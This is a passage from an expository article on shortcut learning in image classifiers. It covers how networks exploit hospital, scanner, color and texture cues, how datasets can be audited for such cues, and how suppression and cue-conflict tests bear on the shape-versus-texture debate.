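The evidence on rulers is weaker. The Jerusalem Post article describes a dataset that combined images from a cancer clinic, where rulers are common, with images from a general dermatology clinic, but gives no measurement. Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* that their algorithm seemed more likely to call a lesion malignant when a ruler was present, but they did not report a controlled test.

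Treatment can also leave objects in an image. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, warn that a network may learn to detect the tube. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, measured the effect using the *AUC*. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Their classifier had an AUC of 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a tube and 0.77 for those without, so it did worse on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, so testing at another hospital may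 not expose this shortcut.

Someone can check for all of these by looking at 50 random images from each label, listing everything that isn't part of the subject, and comparing the two lists. If an object appears in 5% of the images with a given label, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including it at least once. This check would have found the ISIC patches almost immediately, and very probably also the source tag on horse photographs that researchers later found with heatmaps.

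### Traces of the hospital, the scanner and the camera

The best-known story about recording conditions is poorly documented. In it, an army tank detector learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones because all the tank photographs were taken in the same kind of weather. Gwern Branwen collected versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. They differ in their details, and he found no original report of such a system. Medical imaging provides better evidence that classifiers can learn recording conditions.

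Color is one of the cues that can identify the hospital a pathology slide came from. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy and bias* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) covers slides from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. Networks could identify the hospital even after the usual color normalization. Survival and mutation rates also differed between hospitals, so recognizing the hospital helped predict them.

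Ignatov and Malivenko (2024), in *NCT-CRC-HE*, measured how accurately color alone could classify a popular collection of colorectal tissue images with nine classes. A model given only the average red, green and blue of each image exceeded 50% accuracy, compared with about 11% for guessing. A model given a color histogram, which counts the pixels of each color and ignores their positions, exceeded 82%. Some of this accuracy comes from legitimate use of the stain, but the researchers also found faulty color normalization, and compression damage that varied between classes.

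#### Chest X-rays

Zech and colleagues combined chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, with images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from the same mixture, but it scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, so much of the combined score came from telling the hospitals apart.

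A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network also distinguished the emergency department from the inpatient wards with no errors in 6,254 images. The emergency department's scanner came from a different manufacturer, and its images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they reviewed images by hand.

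To isolate the effect, the researchers built five training sets of equal size, each with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between two hospitals. They tested each model on new patients from those hospitals and on images from Indiana University's network.

| Pneumonia rate in training data, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
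| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly pneumonia was correlated with the hospital an image came from, the better the networks scored on images from the hospitals they were trained on. They may also have become worse at recognizing pneumonia elsewhere, but this is less certain because Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia images, which gives each figure in the last column a margin of error of roughly 0.09.

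During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers assembled datasets in which an image's source perfectly predicted its label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced one in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Its 408 positive images came mostly from figures in scientific publications, and its 112,120 negative images came from the NIH, so a network could use any consistent difference between the two sources to predict the label. Networks trained on it did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. Simpler networks showed the same gap.

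In one pair of images, the researchers swapped the left-right markers. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 on the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million on the negative image. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. This single pair shows how strong the effect can be, but the typical effect may be smaller.

A second dataset took both positive and negative images from hospitals in one region of Spain, and networks trained on it also did poorly on outside images. Drawing both classes from similar places therefore isn't enough to prevent shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues point out that an external test isn't enough either, because some cues carry over between hospitals. Networks could still recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals, so the test could miss a shortcut based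 on either.

#### Differences nobody can see

*SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) found a strong cue in breast MRI scans that, unlike markers and reversed colors, people can't see: the strength of the scanner's magnetic field. The researchers took all training images with tumors from 1.5-tesla scanners and all those without from 3-tesla scanners. Two networks reached 99% accuracy on validation images with the same arrangement, but 52% and 55% on a test set without it. Networks trained on ordinary random splits scored between 77% and 82% on test images. Ten repetitions with different patients gave much the same result. When the researchers built the correlation from ethnicity or menopausal status instead, test accuracy stayed around 70%, so the networks relied far less on those attributes. The experiment shows that networks can exploit such correlations, but because the researchers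 created them, it doesn't show how often they occur in hospitals' datasets.

Even devices of the same model can leave distinct traces in their images. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting ultrasound. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, examined four devices of one model and found differences in noise, laser energy and damaged sensors. They corrected the known faults in patient images from two of the devices, then trained networks to identify which device produced each image. The networks reached an AUC of 1.0, and still reached 0.98 on patches 3 millimeters across when they had color information from several wavelengths.

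The researchers then trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease while varying the *phi coefficient* between device and disease. This measure of correlation runs from −1 to 1. If both labels are equally common and so are both devices, a phi of 0.5 or −0.5 means the device predicts the label in 75% of cases (phi is 0.90 for ink color in the digit example). When trained at that strength, the classifier did well only on test data with a similar or stronger correlation in the same direction. When trained at the maximum strength, it predicted disease from the device alone. Classifiers trained without the correlation performed about equally on both devices, although the device traces were still in the images.

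The large photograph collections used to train general-purpose networks contain similar traces. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied JPEG compression settings and camera properties. They measured association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The value for JPEG settings and labels was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 categories, and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. Networks trained on the larger set were more sensitive to these settings.

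Those two collections differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is stronger evidence. The researchers assigned each ImageNet category one of 22 JPEG settings and varied the share of images that followed the assignment. As that share rose, accuracy improved on test images compressed in the same way, but at high shares it fell on the original images. The networks also became better at recognizing resizing and camera make, which nobody had linked to the categories. A network that learns to use one low-level trace may therefore become sensitive to others.

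#### The check: two numbers

The check for this route measures how well the hospital, device or file setting alone predicts the label, and how well a network can recover that attribute from the image. For their hospitals, Zech and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.861 on the first measure and an accuracy above 99.9% on the second. A high value on only one of them does little harm. In the balanced row of the table, the network could presumably still recognize the hospital, but doing so didn't help it predict pneumonia.

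The second number was high for hospitals, departments and devices alike, even after Bender and colleagues corrected the images. It is therefore sensible to assume that a network can recognize the source, and to focus on checking whether the source predicts the label. This check is possible only if the dataset's creators record the site, device, date and processing settings for each image.

### Shortcuts in the training task

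In *self-supervised learning*, the training method generates its own labels from the images. A shortcut can then come from the task itself, even if the photographs are a fair sample of the world.

SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, takes two random crops from each photograph and trains a network to match the pairs within a large batch. This is meant to teach the network to recognize objects, since one crop may show a dog's head and the other its legs. But crops from one photograph usually have similar colors, and the researchers found that color histograms alone were enough to tell images apart.

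They judged the learned features by training a simple classifier on them and measuring its accuracy on ImageNet. With cropping alone, accuracy was about 33%. When they also distorted the colors at random, so that color histograms no longer matched, it rose to about 56%. No other distortion they combined with cropping helped as much. The 23-point gain suggests that matching colors had kept the model from learning many more useful features, though part of the gain may have come from the greater variety that color distortion adds to the training images.

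An earlier paper, *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (Doersch, Gupta and Efros, 2015), describes a subtler color cue. Its network was trained to predict which of eight positions one patch of a photograph occupied relative to another. The researchers left gaps between the patches to prevent trivial solutions, such as following a line from one patch into the next, but the network learned to use *chromatic aberration* instead. A lens bends different colors by slightly different amounts, so one color channel, often green, is shrunk slightly toward the center of the picture. The resulting color fringes reveal where in the photograph each patch came from, so the network could determine their relative position without recognizing their content.

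To test this, they trained a network to predict the absolute position of a single patch. It did poorly on most photographs, but on the tenth where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the center. When they removed the color separation from the images, the error on those photographs rose to 0.321. So chromatic aberration explains a good part of the effect, but only in some photographs.

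Both problems can be checked for by trying to solve the task with the trivial cue alone. For SimCLR, that means matching crops by their histograms and counting how often the match is right. If the count is far above chance, the task doesn't require the network to learn about objects. Comparing labels with recorded metadata would have revealed neither problem, since the label is only the origin or position of a crop. Camera and compression traces should be checked in the same way, because two crops of one photograph share those too. Stojnić and colleagues found that self-supervised networks of the DINO family were less sensitive to such traces than networks trained on labels, but were still affected by them.

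### Auditing a dataset, step by step

The checks can be combined into a routine that starts with the one that takes the least work, a table of counts for each recorded attribute against the label. For the thousand digits, two of the four cells hold 475 images and two hold 25, whereas each would hold about 250 if color were unrelated to the label. A model is likely to fail on the combinations in small cells, and empty cells are worse. The ISIC patches leave one cell empty and the COVID-19 datasets leave two, so a network trained on them has no training examples that contradict the cue. Missing values need a separate column, because the absence of a measurement can also predict the label.

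Nobody records the average color or the background of an image, so checking for these cues takes a second step, a *cue-only classifier*, which is a small model that receives only the suspected cue. For color, the input is a histogram, as in Ignatov and Malivenko's test on tissue images. On the digits, such a model would score 95%. For the background or border, the auditor blacks out the subject. In *A critic evaluation of methods for COVID-19 automatic detection from X-ray images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) blacked out the center of chest X-rays, which removed most of the lungs, and got results similar to those from complete images. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) did the same with skin images in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, and their networks still classified images well above chance when no information about the lesion remained.

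An auditor can also use a classifier that responds to only one image property and apply it to many datasets. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes such classifiers for sharpness and contrast in chest X-rays. If one of them can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, that property differs between the labels. Both properties differed in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither did in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets could still contain other cues that these classifiers don't test, such as markers and patient position.

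A cue-only classifier needs test images from patients who aren't in its training data, because otherwise it may score well by recognizing the patient. Even then, a high score doesn't prove there is a defect in the dataset, since the cue may be legitimate evidence for the task.

#### Measuring the cue in bits

The third step puts cues on a common scale. Accuracy is awkward for this purpose, because a cue may have two values or two hundred, and because a rare disease makes even a useless rule look accurate. *Mutual information* measures how much knowing the cue A reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

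MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A).

H is *entropy*, the average uncertainty in bits. For two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Zeros and ones are equally common, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Once the ink color is known, the labels split 95 to 5, which has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so color carries about 0.71 bits of information about the label. Once the shape is known, the split is 90 to 10, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so shape carries about 0.53 bits.

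Together, the two cues carry 0.83 bits, less than the sum of these amounts, because they partly give the same information about the label. Shape adds only 0.12 bits for a model that already uses color, while color adds 0.30 bits for a model that already uses shape.

Dividing by H(Y), the entropy of the label, makes datasets easier to compare. In the combined X-rays of Zech and colleagues, about 10% of the images have the pneumonia label, so the entropy is 0.48 bits. Knowing the hospital removes 0.15 bits, which is about a third of that uncertainty, even though 0.15 is small compared with 0.71.

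Chance also inflates the measure when a cue has many values. In a dataset of 1,000 images, an irrelevant attribute with 100 values would appear to carry about 0.07 bits, and a unique file number would appear to carry the full entropy of the label. Chance inflates Cramér's V too. Even if compression were unrelated to the labels, uncorrected V would be about 0.03 for ImageNet-1k and 0.04 for ImageNet-21k, a sizable part of the values that Stojnić and colleagues report.

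### The Johns Hopkins audit tool

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration have automated much of this routine in a tool called G-AUDIT. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, by Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, described the method in March 2025, and ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported the study's publication on July 22. A forerunner, *Data AUDIT* (2023), had already identified nearly imperceptible artifacts in medical images.

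G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute two scores. *Utility* is the mutual information between the attribute and the label, adjusted for chance. *Detectability* measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the image. To measure this, the tool divides the dataset into parts, trains a network on all but one part to predict the attribute, and tests it on the part left out. It repeats this until every image has a prediction, then computes the mutual information between the predicted and true values.

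A cue can seem detectable in images that contain no trace of it. If all the digits were turned gray, a network could still guess the original ink color correctly 86% of the time from their shape, because most zeros were red. To avoid this problem, G-AUDIT trains a separate predictor on the images for each label when the label determines what the image looks like, as a disease does. Among the gray zeros alone, shape would not help predict the original ink color.

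Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to the ISIC 2019 collection of 25,331 skin images, with labels reduced to malignant and benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

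The attributes most likely to cause trouble were the year and the original image size, which are probably proxies for the clinic or the camera. They were easy to recover even though the researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions. Skin color was moderately detectable but was not associated with malignancy in this dataset, so using it as a shortcut would not have helped a network predict malignancy.

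In a balanced dataset, a two-valued cue with a utility of 0.05 would match the label in about 63% of images. To find out how much harm such a weak cue could do, the researchers planted a fully visible marker in the images and varied how well it predicted the label. They then tested the trained networks on images in which the marker always indicated the wrong label. When the marker's utility equaled those they had measured for year and image size, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is roughly the worst case, because real attributes are harder to detect than the planted marker and their relation to the label seldom reverses completely.

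An attribute that scores high on both measures is a possible shortcut, but a network may not use it. Detectability measures only whether a network trained to extract the attribute can do so, not how available the attribute is during ordinary training.

### Cues that nobody listed

An audit of this kind can't detect a cue that isn't on its list of attributes. The Jerusalem Post introduces G-AUDIT with the stories about surgical ink and rulers, but the ISIC audit could not have scored ink, rulers or the colored patches, because none of them was listed. Drenkow and colleagues write that their procedure would detect cues such as chest drains automatically, but it can do so only if someone has first recorded which images contain a drain.

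A listed attribute sometimes reveals an unlisted one. Image height has no medical meaning, but its high score is useful because it points to the camera or clinic. A cue that is unrelated to every recorded attribute can't be found this way. Cue-only classifiers can test for properties that nobody recorded, but someone has to suspect the border or the color first. Zech and colleagues could recognize the reversed colors as soon as they saw them while reviewing their images by hand. Won and colleagues' MRI scans look the same at both field strengths, so even careful inspection would not have helped without the scanner records.

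## Testing a trained classifier by changing, removing or opposing the cue

To find out whether a classifier relies on a cue that an audit has flagged, a tester changes the images and compares the classifier's answers. This requires no access to the model's internals, so it also works on a commercial product that returns only a label. The four common tests are accuracy by group, recoloring, suppression and cue conflict. They measure different things, so a classifier can do well on one and very badly on another.

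### Accuracy by group

The tester groups images by label and color and calculates accuracy for each group. This test requires the correct label and cue value for each image, but no image editing.

Accuracy measured on a small group of images is unreliable. A matched test set of 1,000 digits contains only about 25 green zeros. If the classifier's true accuracy on green zeros is 90%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 6 points, so it could be 80% by chance. Reducing the 95% margin of error to 3 points takes about 380 green zeros, which would require more than 15,000 matched images. Writing new digits in the rare combinations of digit and color takes less work.

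Small groups also lower the measured worst-group accuracy, because the lowest of several noisy measurements tends to fall below the true value. If true accuracy is 90% in each of four groups and each group has 25 images, the lowest measured accuracy averages about 84%.

A real gap between groups can have nothing to do with color. If the green zeros came from younger pupils with worse handwriting, a classifier that ignored color would also do worse on them. Some datasets have no conflict examples for a given cue, such as the colored patches in the ISIC skin images. In both cases, the tester can create the necessary images by editing existing ones.

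### Recoloring the same image

The tester runs the classifier on each image twice, changing only the color between runs, and counts how often the answer changes. Each image is compared with itself, so differences in handwriting can't explain the result. The test directly checks counterfactual invariance as Veitch and colleagues define it. It compares the two answers with each other rather than with a label, so the tester can use unlabeled images from the place where the classifier will be used.

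Swapping the red and green channels of the digit images turns one ink color exactly into the other. The color-only rule then changes its answer on every image, while the shape-only rule never changes its answer. The tester should report results for red-to-green and green-to-red changes separately, because a classifier may treat red as evidence for a zero and ignore green.

Photographs are harder to recolor. One approach is *hue rotation*, which moves every color by the same angle around the color wheel and leaves outlines in place. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) tried this in *The Shape of Events* on a ResNet-34, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Its accuracy fell sharply at certain angles, so testing a single angle may miss the problem. The accuracy of a second network held up at every angle. That network had partly learned to imitate a model trained on recordings from event cameras,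 which register changes in brightness but not color.

If accuracy drops when the hues in test images are rotated, the network may be using color as evidence, or the edited images, such as one of a blue banana, may be unlike anything in its training data. Some answers will also change after almost any edit because the classifier's scores for the top classes were already nearly tied. Counting the answers that change after an edit that shouldn't matter, such as a slight shift in position, gives a useful baseline.

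Counting changed answers can also miss a cue that affects only confidence. Suppose the handwriting is neater and legible 97% of the time, so shape now gives odds of about 32 to 1, while color still gives 19 to 1. For a red digit that looks like a zero, the best rule gives odds of about 614 to 1 in favor of zero, or 99.8%. Recoloring it green cuts the odds to 1.7 to 1, or 63%. The answer never changes, so the count is zero, even though color almost outweighs shape. If the classifier returns probabilities, the tester should compare those as well.

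### Removing a cue

A suppression test needs labeled images, but nobody has to record the cue or find conflict examples. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) uses two methods to suppress each of three cues.

| Cue | Method | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Color | Grayscale | Keeps only brightness |
| Color | Channel shuffle | Puts the red, green and blue channels in random order |
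| Texture | Gaussian blur | Smooths everything, including edges |
| Texture | Bilateral filter | Smooths surfaces but largely spares strong edges |
| Shape | Patch shuffle | Cuts the image into square tiles and rearranges them |
| Shape | Patch rotation | Turns each tile but leaves it in its place |

To compare datasets with different numbers of labels, they rescale the result so that guessing scores 0 and the original accuracy scores 1:

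relative accuracy = (A_suppressed − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance).

For the color-only rule on gray digits, this gives (50 − 50) / (95 − 50) = 0. Dividing 50 by 95 would give 53%, which wrongly suggests that the classifier kept about half of its ability.

The tester should first check that the edit removes the cue. The usual grayscale formula gives green about twice the weight of red, because green looks brighter to people. On a scale from 0 to 255, pure red ink becomes a gray of 76 and pure green ink a gray of 150, so a network that had learned to detect a strong signal in the green channel could still tell the two inks apart. The tester therefore has to draw every digit in the same shade of gray. Channel shuffling is also flawed, because on average it leaves a third of the red digits red and turns a third green and a third blue, which mixes unchanged, reversed and meaningless colors.

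Edits also damage cues they are meant to preserve. Burgert and colleagues measured this on 800 ImageNet photographs, scoring how much fine detail (texture) and edge structure (shape) remained after each edit, with 1 for the original image. Gaussian blur reduced the texture score to 0.35 but also reduced the shape score to 0.66. The bilateral filter preserved shape better (0.80) but removed less texture (0.52). Shuffling a six-by-six grid of tiles reduced the shape score to 0.18 and left the texture score at 1.00. The texture score may overstate how well shuffling preserves texture, because it can't rise above 1 and so can't reflect the new edges between tiles.

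Even an edit that changes only the cue makes the images unfamiliar to the classifier. Kihara and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-34 fell from 73.9% accuracy on ImageNet to 62.4% in grayscale, and part of that 11.5-point drop came from never having trained on grayscale images. A control edit that makes the images equally unfamiliar but leaves the cue in place helps separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of losing the cue.

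Burgert and colleagues built such a control for patch shuffling by drawing the tile borders onto the unshuffled photograph. With an eight-by-eight grid, a standard ResNet-50 scored 0.54 with the lines alone and 0.07 with the tiles shuffled. The lines alone reduced accuracy by almost half, possibly in part because they interrupted contours, and shuffling the tiles clearly reduced it further. For the digits, a suitable control would be to add the same blue tint to every image, which would make the images look new but keep red and green distinguishable.

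### Setting two cues against each other

The green 0s and red 1s are enough for a cue-conflict test of color against shape. With photographs, the tester usually has to create the conflicting images.

The usual score is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either cue. With only two labels, every answer matches one cue or the other, so a misread digit counts as a decision based on color. The shape-only rule would appear to follow color on 10% of the conflict digits. The tester can avoid this by using only clearly legible digits.

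When a classifier can choose among many labels, some of its answers may match neither cue, and the shape score leaves these out. Suppose a network gives the shape's label for 200 of 1,000 images, the texture's label for 100 and some other label for 700. Its shape score is 200 out of 300, or 67%, although it gave the shape's label for only 20% of the images.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) makes the related objection that a score setting shape against texture does not measure how good a model is at using either, and that a model can be good at both. It instead uses pairs of images with the same local textures, arranged differently to depict different objects. The score measures how well a model recognizes both images in a pair, which requires some sensitivity to how the parts fit together. The 86 models in the study differed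 in this ability.

The result also depends on how strong each cue is in the images. Color is easier to extract from thick, bright strokes than from thin, pale ones. A single percentage therefore describes the classifier's preference only at the cue strengths tested.

### The same digits under every test

The table compares three rules on the thousand digits. The combined rule, which is statistically the best, gives color odds of 19 to 1 and shape odds of 9 to 1.

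| Test | Color-only rule | Shape-only rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on matched images | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Answers changed by swapping the inks | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Accuracy with all ink the same gray | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy with shape destroyed | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Conflict digits labeled by color | 100% | 10% | 100% |

The combined rule gives the same answers as the color-only rule on every colored digit. On gray digits it uses shape instead and scores 90%, the same as the rule that never used color. A tester who ran only the grayscale test would see accuracy fall by 5 points and might well approve the combined rule.

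Both results are correct, because the tests measure different things. Suppression measures how much accuracy depends on the cue being present, and it depends less on that cue if the classifier can also use a second one. Cue conflict measures which cue determines the prediction when both are present but disagree. Which test to use should depend on what is likely to change in use. If everyone switches to black pens, the combined rule will lose 5 points of accuracy, as the grayscale test predicts. If people start picking up either pen at random, its accuracy will drop to 50%, and only the group, recoloring and conflict tests can reveal that risk in advance.

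### Do ImageNet networks go by texture?

The best-known dispute about what image classifiers rely on depends largely on this difference between tests. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues used neural style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images with the shape of one object and the texture of another. Convolutional networks (CNNs) tended to name the object that matched the texture, while people tended to name the one that matched the shape. The researchers concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet are biased toward texture, and their images became a standard test.

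Burgert and colleagues raise three objections to those images. One is that the images took more than texture from the second object. An image with the shape of a boat and the texture of a chair also had the chair's colors and pieces of its outline, so a network that classified it as a chair may have recognized those pieces rather than the texture.

Another objection is that style transfer covered the background as well as the object, so the texture cue filled much more of the image than the shape cue. Tartaglini and colleagues' results support this, since their networks classified more by shape as the background texture faded.

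The remaining objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have steered uncertain people toward shape. This could exaggerate the difference between people and networks, but it can't explain the networks' answers.

Burgert and colleagues also object to forcing a choice between cues, because a network may follow one cue when cues conflict without depending on it in ordinary images. They replaced the conflict images with suppression tests on 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories. Twenty people saw each photograph in only one version, for a fifth of a second, and chose a name from an alphabetical list or clicked "not clear". The networks classified the same images. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

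| | Overall shape disrupted (3 × 3 tiles) | Local shape disrupted (6 × 6 tiles) | Texture suppressed | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| Vision Transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

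The standard ResNet-50 performed fairly well without color or texture but badly when small tiles broke up local shapes. Burgert and colleagues therefore conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased toward texture. Modern training, which is longer and distorts the images more, raised the same architecture's score from 28% to 62%. CLIP, which learned to match 400 million images with their captions, came closest to the human results. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from captions is the reason, but CLIP also trained on far more images than most of the other models.

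#### How far the numbers carry

The evidence for ranking local shape above texture is weaker than it looks in the table, because the edits were not equally strong. By the researchers' measurements, the bilateral filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Stronger smoothing would probably have narrowed the gap between 80% and 28%. When the researchers suppressed two cues at a time, networks did best with shape alone, less well with texture alone and very poorly with color alone. This supports their ranking, but the "shape alone" images were made with the same filter and still contained some texture.

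The photographs were also easy, mostly those that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence. Across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy with texture suppressed and 24% with local shape disrupted. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of categories, but texture mattered much more than it had on the easy photographs. The network relied unusually little on local shape for some categories, including zebras, stone walls and guacamole. Color follows the same pattern. In grayscale, the standard ResNet-50 kept 92% of its accuracy on the easy photographs, whereas Kihara and colleagues' ResNet-34 kept 84% on the full set of categories.

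Comparing people with networks within one column is safer because both saw the same edit, but the result still depends on the scoring. A network's answer counted only if it gave the correct category a probability above 50%. When the researchers accepted the network's top choice instead, the standard ResNet-50 kept 36% under local-shape disruption, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, rose from 65% to 75%, almost level with people. The human participants could decline to answer, so neither scoring method treats people and networks exactly alike.

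Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some modern training methods resemble the test edits. Several of their networks were trained on images with rectangles erased or pasted in from other images, so shuffled tiles differed less from what they were trained on. They also note that color, texture and shape overlap too much for any edit to isolate one completely, that shuffling and filtering add artifacts, and that briefly showing people images from 16 categories is a narrow test of human vision. A high score on shuffled tiles shows that a network can do without the arrangement of the pieces, but not that it is good at recognizing shape.

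Kayyam (2026) still defends a strong form of the original view in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, arguing that texture bias comes from the architecture of purely feed-forward convolutional networks and that more data or augmentation won't remove it. The two ResNet-50 rows are evidence against the claim that training can't change much, because both use the same architecture. But the better-trained version lost 13% of its accuracy when the filter weakened texture, compared with 2% for people, so the results don't show that training alone can close the gap.

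Kihara and colleagues treat cue conflict and suppression as complementary tests, and in their experiment the two gave consistent results. The network trained on event-camera data followed shape more often than the ordinary network in the conflict images, and it lost accuracy faster as they shuffled the images in smaller tiles.

### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues also tested whether reliance on each cue varies with the kind of image. They trained the same architecture, ResNet-50, on five datasets of everyday photographs, five of medical images and five of aerial or satellite images.

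The networks for everyday photographs depended most on local shape and lost little accuracy without color. Removing color sharply reduced accuracy on most of the medical datasets, which included stained tissue, blood cells and skin lesions, but not on chest X-rays, which are already gray. The aerial and satellite networks also lost a good deal of accuracy without color, but they were the most sensitive to the loss of texture, probably because fields and residential areas differ more in surface pattern than in outline.

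Part of the difference may come from pretraining. In the main comparison, most of the everyday-photograph networks had first been trained on ImageNet, while the others started from random weights. When the researchers also pretrained the satellite networks on ImageNet, the drop in performance from removing texture or color was up to 20% smaller, although the overall pattern remained. The medical averages also include some weak classifiers. Averaged over categories, accuracy on the original images was only 54% for skin lesions and 44% for retinal photographs, so there was less accuracy to lose.

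Converting images to grayscale removes a stain's diagnostic contrasts along with the laboratory's tint, so the medical results don't show that these networks use a color shortcut. A tester could check for reliance on the tint alone by shifting it slightly, keeping the contrast between tissue structures, and counting the answers that change.

### When only the outline is left

Shuffling tiles tests a network without overall shape, so it can't show what the network can do with overall shape alone. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University tested that in a study published in *iScience* in September 2026. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods, using altered versions of 240 images from 48 everyday categories.

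Some images were solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no recognizable contour. Others were filled with many small copies of an object, which kept the inner details but removed the single large outline. No network matched the human pattern across all conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone.

With so many networks, the result is unlikely to come from a quirk of one design, but the cause of the gap is less clear. A comparison of finished networks doesn't test what different training would do, so it can't establish the claim in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) that the gap is a structural problem that more data or larger models won't solve. Silhouettes also have the same drawback as gray photographs, in that people know them from signs and shadow plays, while a network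 trained on photographs may have seen very few.

Another experiment found a similar gap, but its size varied between networks. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) compared 50 people with 1,038 networks on black-and-white pictures of objects broken into fragments. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, the group's paper on the same experiment, reports that most of the networks did barely better than chance and that only those trained on very large datasets began to approach human accuracy. More training data may therefore narrow the gap, contrary to Voss's account.

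A network can recognize some silhouettes without using the whole shape, because a silhouette still has local features, such as the curve of an ear. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* cites an earlier finding that networks classified silhouettes with about 40% accuracy. Baker, Lu and colleagues took silhouettes that networks had classified correctly and made two altered sets, one that rearranged the parts but kept many of the local edges, and one that kept the overall shape. They concluded in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) that networks can encode short stretches of edge and how these relate, but apparently not how they fit together as a whole.

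### What the three studies jointly support

The 2019 study, Burgert and colleagues' experiments and the *iScience* study are all compatible with a network that recognizes objects mainly from small pieces of the image and makes limited use of the overall outline. Much of the disagreement is about what to call those pieces. For example, a patch of chair leg in a style-transfer image was counted as texture in the 2019 study, but Burgert and colleagues would call it local shape.

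With texture suppressed, the standard ResNet-50 lost ten times as large a share of its accuracy as people did, so networks can still depend more on texture than people do, even if texture is not the cue they depend on most. The three studies don't support the broader claim that convolutional networks ignore shape, and the effect of modern training makes it unlikely that architecture alone determines how much they rely on each cue.

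Results for color vary too much between datasets to support a general claim about how much any architecture relies on it. A standard ResNet-50 loses only 8% of its accuracy on easy everyday photographs when they are converted to grayscale. The same architecture trained on the thousand digits would very likely classify them by ink color.

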